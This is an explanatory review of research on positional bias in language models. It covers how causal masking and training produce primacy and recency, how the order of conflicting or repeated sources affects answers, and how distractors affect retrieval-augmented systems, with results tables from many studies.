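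Some measurements don't fit the masking theory well. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributed to next-word predictions at each layer. The preference for recent tokens grew steadily with depth, while the preference for early ones was slight and shrank, which is the opposite of what masking alone should do. The next word in a short text often depends on the words just before it, which could account for some of the preference for recent tokens, but the pattern persisted when the researchers scrambled the words.

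### What training adds

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that position bias is an adaptation to what a model has to retrieve during training. Some text requires information from anywhere in the context, and some mostly requires what came last. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory:

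- **Free recall:** the model had to list all the nouns in any order. All three models recalled nearly everything, and they tended to begin with the start of the list.
- **Running span:** the model had to list the last few nouns, between one and seven of them. Recall was better for nouns closer to the end.
- **Both together:** the GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began its answers from either end of the list.

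Recency follows from the demands of the running span task. Primacy is harder to explain, since free recall requires every noun equally. To test whether the network's design caused it, Salvatore and colleagues gave the free recall task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory, had strong primacy. T5, a transformer whose input tokens can all attend to one another, was about equally accurate at every list position and about equally likely to begin with any noun. The same training produced primacy only in networks that process the list from left to right.

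They also disrupted the attention layers with a strong sink, where later tokens gave the first one more than 80% of their attention on average. In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, but most for the first noun. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Results on the running span task hardly changed. Disrupting a whole layer could damage much else, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses. This suggests that sinks help these models retrieve information from the whole list, and that primacy is connected with that function.

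### Which observations separate the accounts

The first tokens have the most influence even in an untrained network, which retrieval demands can't explain because the network hasn't been trained to recall anything. But the design alone can't explain why the same GPT-2 design developed primacy after training on one task and recency after training on another. Results on larger models are consistent with this, since Qwen2.5-7B favoured late passages and other transformers favoured early ones.

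Position bias in the small lookup networks of Wu and colleagues depended on both design and training data. Networks with positional encoding developed a U-shaped accuracy curve when the correct item in the training data was always either first or last. No U-shape appeared when the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere, or was always first, always in the middle or always last. Without positional encoding, a network with a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last, although the training data favoured both equally, so the design limited which biases the network could learn. The explanation for large models depends on whether ordinary text favours both ends in a similar way, which is unknown.

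Mamba has no attention and instead keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates with each token. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version on lists of 8 to 128 statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked about one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the start and the end. A small part of the memory retained the earliest statements, and recall of the first one dropped sharply when the researchers interfered with that part, but not when they interfered with a random part of the same size. The advantage for statements near the end came from gradual decay of older content, and inserting random words before the question largely removed this advantage.

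A U-shape therefore doesn't require attention, although processing from left to right may be important. A U-shaped accuracy curve also can't confirm the theory of masks and residual connections, since a different mechanism can produce the same curve. The theory's close match with measured influence is stronger evidence for it.

### Why options placed before a passage cannot draw on it

The causal mask also has a more direct effect, which doesn't depend on influence fading with distance. If a reading test puts the answer options before the passage, the options' hidden states can't contain any information from the passage, because the mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. The last token can still attend to both, but the network has to match the passage with options it processed without that information.

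In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave four reading tests to 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, placing the passage either first or last in the prompt. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was nearly the same as with no passage at all.

They ruled out two other explanations. If the models were unused to the format, seeing examples should help, but five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models forgot the options while processing the passage, they should be unable to repeat them, but they reproduced 94.7% of the options exactly, compared with 93.5% when the passage came first. The accuracy gap between the two orders also depended on the type of network. It was 18.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model, 2.3 points for Flan-T5, whose input tokens can attend in both directions, and close to zero for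 Dream, which doesn't process text strictly from left to right.

Ok and Lee then intervened in the networks and the prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3 |
| The same, with the options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5 |
| The same, with the options' hidden states copied from the better order | 60.5 |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8 |

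Repeating the options after the passage recovers just over half of the gap, because the second copy can use the passage. Copying the hidden states recovers less but is more direct evidence, since the prompt doesn't change. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret because it reduced accuracy to 12 points below the level with the passage last, so it must have disturbed the models in some other way too.

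The mask doesn't fully explain this gap either. It blocks all four options equally, yet the loss was 22.4 points when the correct answer was A and only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, which suggests that distance or a preference for certain letters also contributes.

The effect also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In a simulated RAG system with one gold passage and four distractors, ten of the models did better when the question came after the passages than before. The difference was 15.1 points on a score that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

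### From influence to answers

Most of these theories are about a token's influence on a hidden state, which is not the same as its influence on a judgment. The usual measure of influence is how much the output changes when an input token changes very slightly. A token can change the output a lot without favouring one answer over another. If nothing else in the context is relevant to the question, even a token with little influence can decide the answer.

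Influence also varies far more with position than accuracy does. In the trained Qwen2 network, Chowdhury found that influence was about 1,000 times greater at the most sensitive positions than at the least sensitive, up from about 100 times before training. If accuracy followed influence closely, a model like this could hardly use the middle of a context, but current large models lose only a few points of accuracy there. Chowdhury doesn't equate influence with retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between them to future work.

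The difference arises partly because trained attention depends on content. In another test, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without marking the boundaries. The trained network had sharp peaks of influence where each new excerpt began, and the untrained one had none. A trained network can therefore give weight to a token in the middle based on content, even though the average profile still dips there. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed at the middle could remove the dip.

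Reasoning before answering can also help a model work around this problem. Every token it writes comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, so the model can restate a fact from the middle of the context near its answer. It can also compare each option with the passage after processing both. When Ok and Lee tested Gemini 3 Flash with its thinking mode off, placing the passage last lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 2.0 points. The loss fell less for the smaller models, from 14.7 points to 7.5, perhaps because they reason less well. Reasoning did not remove the causal mask, so the hidden states of the original options still contained nothing from the passage.

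## When sources disagree, does the one shown first win?

The first source often wins, but not in every model or task. Six small open models all did better on health questions when the correct document came before an incorrect one, though for one model the difference could be due to chance. Other tests have found an advantage for the later source, and two frontier models weighing scientific results showed almost no preference for either position. Order matters more when sources disagree than when a model looks up a single fact, because each source can supply a complete answer.

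### One right document and one wrong one

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used the 920 yes/no questions of *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark that pairs each health question with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The prompt contained an instruction to answer from the given context, followed by the question and the two pages, without identifying the source of either page.

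The six models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and ran without thinking mode. Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They did not sample an answer, so random word choice can't explain a change between the two orders. These are the average accuracies:

| Documents in the context | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4 |
| Correct only | 91.6 |
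| Incorrect only | 42.5 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4 |

When the correct page came first, the models scored about the same as they did with no documents. They scored 11 points lower than that when the incorrect page came first, even though the correct page was still included.

Each question has only two possible answers, so a model whose answer flips when the page order is reversed must have followed the page in the same position both times. The accuracies and flip rates therefore show how often each model followed the first page in both orders, and how often it followed the second in both. All figures are percentages of the 920 questions.

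| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Flip rate | Followed first page both times | Followed second page both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 61.5 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5 | 71.3 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 | 72.9 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
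| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

When order decided the answer, Qwen3-8B nearly always gave the first page's answer, while Llama-3.1-8B gave the second page's about a third of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's 2.1-point accuracy gap is small enough to be chance, but it still changed its answer on one question in nine. Qwen3.5-9B is only slightly larger than Qwen3-8B, which had a 15.2-point gap, so the difference between their gaps probably comes more from training than from size.

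### Confidence gives little warning

One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page recommended exercise to people with poor cholesterol numbers, and the other stated that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, each time with a probability that rounds to 100%.

This case was extreme, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in general. Putting the incorrect page first lowered average accuracy by 11.1 points but average confidence (the probability of the chosen answer) by only 1.1. The typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 8.4 to 16.8 points. Disagreement between the pages also did not reliably make the models less certain. When Han and colleagues started with the incorrect page alone and then added the correct one before it, four of the six models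 became more certain on average.

A written answer may not reveal the conflict either. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, put two contradictory names into collections of news articles and asked 12 models questions such as who edited a certain newspaper. GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of context, and gave both names 13 times with 25,000 words. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages mentioning a conflict, but most conflicts still went unmentioned in a smaller test without that instruction. The models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and might have mentioned more conflicts with more reasoning.

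### A score for declining to answer

A medical system could decline doubtful questions and leave them to a person. The simplest rule is to answer only when confidence is high, but this fails if the model is confidently wrong. Han and colleagues propose a conflict-aware abstention score:

s = (1 − α)c − αr

Here c is the model's confidence, r is the estimated probability that it is confidently wrong, and α sets the balance between them, at 0.5 in the main experiments. The system answers the questions with the highest scores. Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.98 and an estimated risk of 0.70, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.35, so the less confident answer ranks higher.

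A small statistical classifier estimates r from the model's uncertainty and from numerical summaries of the question and documents. Han and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions, counting wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 as confidently wrong, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much the new score raised accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ranking answers by confidence alone.

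| Share of questions answered | Incorrect page only | Incorrect page, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

When models saw only the incorrect page, they did slightly worse on the quarter of questions they were most confident about than on the full set, which explains why the new score could help so much. The test set was small, so a quarter of it is only about 46 answers per model.

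A more serious problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition. They trained the one for conflicting pages only on cases where the incorrect page came first. A deployed system would have no information about which page was incorrect, so it would have no way to determine whether that classifier applied. The results show that the documents contain useful warning signs beyond the model's confidence, but a realistic test would mix both orders in training and testing.

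### When the model knows where each document came from

Real documents usually have a source, which should matter more than their position. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models two documents about an invented agency, crime or disaster. One was written in the style of a reliable source, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, and contained the correct figure, while the other was written in the style of a poor source, such as a fan fiction site, and contained a slightly different figure. Each had a web address. Irrelevant documents filled out the context, and the prompt included an instruction to discard less trustworthy sources.

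The test covered 12 pairings of a reliable source with a poor one, with 600 questions for each. The documents were in random order, so Ahdritz and Kleiman could compare accuracy when the reliable source came first with accuracy when it came second. They published a 95% confidence interval for each difference. The estimates below are the midpoints of those intervals, in percentage points, and a positive number means the model was more accurate with the reliable source first.

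| Model | Average difference | Range over the 12 pairings | Intervals that exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +14 | +7 to +19 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −22 to −1 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2 | −9 to +6 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 0 | −3 to +5 | 3 |

Given the same task and prompt, Llama 3.3 favoured the first source and GPT-4o favoured the second. A pipeline that put its best source first would have helped Llama 3.3 and harmed GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the result shows that language models do not all favour the same position.

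Order affected GPT-4o most when the poor source was Reddit or fan fiction, which also misled it most often. Order had little effect when the poor source was an unattributed, conspiratorial text. One explanation is that position has more influence when the model treats the sources as closer in quality. The reasoning model o3-mini made few errors in any pairing, which left little room for an order effect. But frequent errors don't always come with a strong order effect, since Gemma 3 27B was wrong about as often as GPT-4o and did not consistently favor either position.

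Each question appeared in only one order, so the test can't give a flip rate, and Gemma's could still be high.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, compared the effects of position and source labels in a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b. The model read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one of the words. Fitch tested each pair of words in four versions, swapping both the order of the documents and the word that each recommended. Averaging over the four versions cancels any general bias toward one word, which swapping only the order of the documents would not do.

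The first document had an advantage in all ten prompt designs that Fitch tried, which differed only in the headings and sentences around the same disagreement. The size of the advantage varied fivefold. An otherwise undecided model would choose the first document's word with a probability of 54% in the weakest case and 71% in the strongest. In one design, one document was presented as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. The model favoured the update about four times as strongly as it favoured whichever document came first. That ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from 13 pairs of words and a single model, but it shows that a clear label can outweigh position.

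### Measuring a shift in belief

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities instead of yes/no answers. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model receives a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell, along with results from related experiments. It then estimates the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

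Igoe and colleagues express changes in belief in decibans (dB). A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and its value in decibans is 10 × log₁₀ of those odds, so a probability of 50% is 0 dB and odds of 10 to 1 are 10 dB. Adding 1 dB multiplies the odds by 1.26, which moves a belief from 50% to about 56%, or from 90% to about 92%. Decibans are useful here because a result that multiplies the odds by a fixed amount adds the same number of decibans whatever the model believed before.

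In the order test, one relevant result that clearly supported the hypothesis appeared 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same sequence. The test covered 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology. The measure was the belief with the relevant result in first place minus the average belief over the three later positions, so a positive value means the result counted for more when it came first.

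| Model | First-position advantage (dB) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, thinking | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, thinking | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

The Qwen3 model used here has 30 billion parameters, and the three Ibis0 models are versions of it that Igoe and colleagues trained to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a number directly, while the others write their probability as text. The two frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, ran at high reasoning effort.

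All of these shifts are small. The largest would move a belief from 50% to 56%, and the one for Claude Opus 5 would move it from 50% to 48%. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts of the seven models but also had the largest order effect, so order can still affect a model that forecasts accurately.

Thinking lowered the first-position advantage by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 and 0.45 dB in Ibis0. The Qwen3 result is similar to the finding that thinking mode made accuracy on factual questions more even across positions. In Ibis0, however, a small preference for the first position became a slightly larger preference for later ones. Thinking may therefore give later evidence more weight without removing the effect of order.

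These are averages, so shifts in opposite directions on different hypotheses may have cancelled out. The test also contained no real disagreement, because the nine other results were neutral. It measures how position changes the weight of a single piece of evidence, and position may matter more when a model has to choose between two opposing pieces.

### Does conflicting evidence add up?

A second EDB-Bio test did include a conflict. Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result and made a refuting version of it. For a drug experiment, they reversed the direction of the effect on the gene but kept its size and statistical significance. They showed the model each result alone and both together.

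If a model treats a supporting result and a refuting result as separate pieces of evidence, their combined effect should equal the sum of their individual effects in decibans (dB). Suppose the model starts at 50%. The supporting result alone raises its belief to 80% (+6.0 dB), and the refuting result alone lowers it to 30% (−3.7 dB). Together they should raise it by 2.3 dB, to about 63%. If the model stated 50% after seeing both, it would be off by 2.3 dB.

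Igoe and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the pair, so order effects largely cancel out of this measure. The measure tests whether a model combines conflicting evidence consistently, and a model that ignores order could still fail to do so.

Qwen3 was off by 7.54 dB without thinking, enough to move a belief from 50% to 85%. With thinking, the error was 2.87 dB. Training reduced the error to just under 1 dB in the two Ibis0 models that write out their probability, with or without thinking, but only to 4.16 dB in the classifier. GPT-5.6-sol had the smallest error, at 0.26 dB, and Claude Opus 5 was off by 1.55 dB.

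Departing from the sum can be reasonable, because the rule assumes that the two results are independent once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. A scientist who sees two nearly identical experiments with opposite results might reasonably suspect a fault in the method and discount both. If the two results have equal and opposite weights, the belief stays the same whether they are discounted or added. The two approaches differ only when a model gives one result more weight than its opposite, as in the example above. An error as large as 7.54 dB is still hard to defend, and the much smaller error with thinking suggests that the model could combine the results better than it did when it answered immediately.

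### Is there a general direction?

Several other studies found an advantage for the first source. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write balanced summaries of conflicting texts. They estimated each text's contribution by how much including it helped a separate language model predict the summary. The first text contributed most for all seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first text's share was 69% when the texts described different people or things with the same name, about twice an even share. When the texts gave opposing viewpoints, its share was 35%, and an even share was roughly 22%. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also reports a primacy effect when supporting and opposing documents are both present.

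Other studies found that the source shown last had more influence. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite predictions, such as whether a patient's risk would be high or low. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. Order mattered much more for the written summary than for the measurements, which remained influential in either position. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared a claim by the user with a claim in a document and found that models relied more on whichever came immediately before the question.

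Differences between models can't easily explain all of this, because Qwen3-8B was in both the health test and the test with numbers. Part of the explanation might be that models prefer the source nearest the question. In the health test, the question came before the documents, so the first document was nearest. In the two studies where models favoured the later source, the question came at the end. But such a preference doesn't fit Gemma 4 or the non-thinking Qwen3 in EDB-Bio, which favoured the first position although the question or hypothesis came last. Moving the question while keeping the documents in place would test the explanation.

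Research on human judgment doesn't resolve the contradiction either. Hogarth and Einhorn's model would predict primacy in both the health test and the test with numbers, since each involved a single judgment at the end, but the two tests had opposite results.

Primacy is therefore common, especially in small models that answer without thinking, but it isn't a general rule. The size of the effect varies even more than its direction. Moving a document from second place to first shifted Gemma 4's judgment by 1.5 to 7.7 decibans (dB), depending on the prompt. The largest shift in EDB-Bio was about 1 dB, perhaps because nothing there opposed the result that moved.

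Newer and stronger models tend to show smaller order effects when the task has a definite answer. GPT-5.6-sol had no measurable preference in EDB-Bio, and text order hardly affected GPT-6 Sol in the earlier test with conflicting reports. Summaries may be harder because they have no single correct answer and the model has to decide how much space each view deserves. GPT-5 still drew most on the first text when summarizing.

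## Does the mix of retrieved passages matter more than their order?

For short factual questions, the mix of passages matters much more than their order. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave the model Qwen 2.5 7B the top five passages from each of several search systems, in several orders. Switching from the weakest search system to the strongest raised accuracy from 51% to about 70%, while reordering the same five passages changed it by at most 3.2 points.

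This comparison slightly overstates the error caused by the mix, because a better search system supplies better evidence, which should change answers, while reordering the same passages should not. The mix causes a comparable kind of error only when it changes an answer without adding information. This can happen when the context contains distractors or several copies of one report.

### Paraphrases and independent documents

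Five web pages that make the same claim may come from five investigations or from one press release. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* tested whether this difference affects models' answers. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other. Each of four models first answered from what it had learned in training, then received documents that all opposed its answer. These were either independent documents or a GPT-4o model's paraphrases of a single document.

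DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer on 67.6% of questions when the documents were independent and on 76.5% when they were paraphrases. Paraphrases also changed more answers for the other three models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. But independent documents changed answers sooner. For Llama 3.1 70B, one or two independent documents changed more answers than one or two paraphrases, and paraphrases had the larger effect only as more documents were added.

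Part of the gap may come from the amount of text rather than repetition. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents per side of a question, while a model can write any number of paraphrases, so the paraphrase sets may often have been larger. Text written by another language model might also influence models more than ordinary web text does, but then a single paraphrase should have done better than it did.

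Further documents changed far fewer answers when the models started with conflicting evidence, one document on each side, and each additional paraphrase had less effect. Independent documents now influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on the smaller models. This balanced setting also showed a small primacy effect, as Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 points more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

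Asking a model which document swayed it is not very helpful. On 200 questions, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model was right 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random guess among nine documents, so its answers contain some information but are usually wrong. The test may be a little too strict, since removing one document out of nine often makes little difference, and the most influential one may lead by a tiny margin.

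Step-by-step reasoning shifted the models' probabilities by less than half a point on average. However, the models were asked to reason only after they had answered, which encourages them to justify that answer. They might do better if they reasoned first.

### Repetition without a second source

People who hear a claim from several sources have a good reason to believe it more, provided that the sources are independent. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated this from mere repetition. They gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products, such as two different birth dates. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. In this simple conflict, the models generally favoured the government. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways, averaging over all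 orders of the tables and the answer options:

| Change to the social media side | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Second copy of the table, from a different user | 33.9 |
| Second user named above the same single table | 6.2 |
| Second copy of the table, from the same user | 30.0 |

Printing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had much less effect, and the models still preferred the government's claim. The amount of text therefore mattered more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also found that splitting or merging the same records can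 change how much weight a model gives them, in ways that differ between models.

Copies are common in real search results. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a duplicate detector on 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of these matches, most of the genuine ones were wire stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

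They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, with invented outlets as the sources. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted as true.

| Evidence in the context | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
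| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence. The error is therefore treating three copies as stronger evidence than one, not accepting the claim itself. Both small models made this error when the copies came from different outlets, and a note that all the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference. With ten copies, their acceptance rates fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4.

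Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the shared source into account. It rejected or declined to confirm every claim when it had the note, and accepted only 1% when a table listed each report's original source without instructions for using it. It accepted 64% of claims with one report and 76% with three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. But acceptance rose to 100% with three differently worded reports, even though different wording doesn't show that the reporters worked independently. When a note identified those reports as rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36% of the claims.

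### Recognising a source and using it

A model might make these mistakes because it doesn't identify dependent or unreliable sources, or because it identifies them but doesn't use that information in its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested these two explanations separately in 13 models. In some scenarios, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its last eight reports while the other had been right in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. In other scenarios, they varied whether two reports came from separate observations or from a shared one.

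| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source almost every time. GPT-6 Sol always sided with it, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records. GPT-5.4 gave a lot of weight to independence and little to reliability, and GPT-6 Sol did the reverse.

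GPT-6 Sol does sometimes consider independence, despite its 0.7. In a second test, which kept the number of reports and speakers the same, its choices changed by 42.3 points when the reports came from separate observations. Qwen3.5-27B also showed a sensible pattern in that series. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2.0 points, having a second person pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7, and giving that person a separate observation changed them by 58.7. These results suggest that not all models simply count repetitions. However, the scenarios stated the origin of each report, whereas a model reading GroupQA's web documents had to work it out.

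A model can fail to use information that is in its context. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about each source in plain prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Listing the facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where one clinical trial can produce several publications. In three groups of tests, GPT-5.5 correctly picked out the independent study in all ten attempts per group. When it had to weigh the evidence instead, it gave too much credit to a second paper from the same trial in all five attempts per group. The number of attempts is small. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports an even sharper gap on logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer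 when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when it appeared as evidence.

### How much should a repeated report count?

Copies of a report should add no evidence, but separate reports that share a source can still contain new information. Two journalists who interview the same witness may each mishear a different detail, so their agreement helps rule out their own mistakes, but not the witness's. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems in which the correct weight for the evidence has an exact value.

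Each problem has a hidden yes/no fact and three reports from each of two sources. Each report is right with probability 0.65. The researchers vary δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0 the reports err independently, and at δ = 1 they are effectively copies. One report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source multiply them by 1.86^w, where w is the number of independent reports they are equivalent to.

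| δ | Correct weight w | Correct belief, starting from 50% | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as nearly three independent reports. At that weight, its estimate would rise from 50% to about 86%, when the correct figure is 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights at δ = 0.3 and 0.6 to within 0.002. GPT-6 Luna's estimates stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned before answering and the other two did not, so the difference may come from reasoning as much as from the models themselves.

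These results show that the strongest current models can weigh dependent evidence correctly when the prompt states exactly how reliable and how dependent the reports are, but a search system doesn't provide those figures. Removing repetition can also discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the first report from each source. At δ = 0, the three reports shared a label but had independent errors, so the later reports were still useful. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their probabilities became wrong by about 21 percentage points (root mean square error).

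### What a distractor costs

Ideally, a distractor would have no effect on the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues used an existing measure of how far a passage falls short of that ideal. They give a model the question q and a single passage p, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. For a passage without the answer, the distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

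Suppose the question is who played a certain character in a film, and the passage praises the cast without naming that actor. If the model abstains with probability 0.15, the passage's distracting effect is 0.85. Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its distracting effect is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. The measure covers slightly more than distraction, because a model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory also fails to abstain.

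In a controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B received one gold passage and four others, with the gold passage placed in each of the five positions in turn. The test used 1,500 short factual questions from three datasets, with passages from Wikipedia. In some versions, one of the other four passages was a hard distractor in a fixed position. The figures show accuracy (%) by position of the gold passage.

| Other passages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
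|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the gold passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Across all the controlled tests, its position changed accuracy by up to about 5 points. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points on average, wherever the gold passage was.

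A hard distractor was more likely to mislead the model at the start or end of the list, where the measured distracting effect was 36 to 44%, than in the middle, where it was 28 to 34%. Distractors are therefore more misleading in the same positions where gold passages are more helpful. But the distractor's position had a small effect compared with its presence. With the gold passage in the same places, moving the hard distractor from third to fifth lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points.

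### Rearranging real search results

A real search system may return several gold passages or none, along with any number of distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on another 1,500 questions, using the top five or ten passages from four search systems. The four systems were BM25, which matches words, and BGE, which compares meanings, each with and without a reranker. The reranker is a second model that rescores the first 25 results.

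They compared five arrangements, with the question always after the passages:

- **Best first** keeps the search system's ranking.
- **Best last** reverses it.
- **Shuffled** is random.
- **Favoured positions** puts the highest-ranked passages where the model had made the best use of a gold passage in the controlled test.
- **Safe positions** puts them where a hard distractor had done the least harm.

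This table shows accuracy (%) with the top five passages from BGE and the reranker.

| Model | Best first | Best last | Shuffled | Favoured positions | Safe positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
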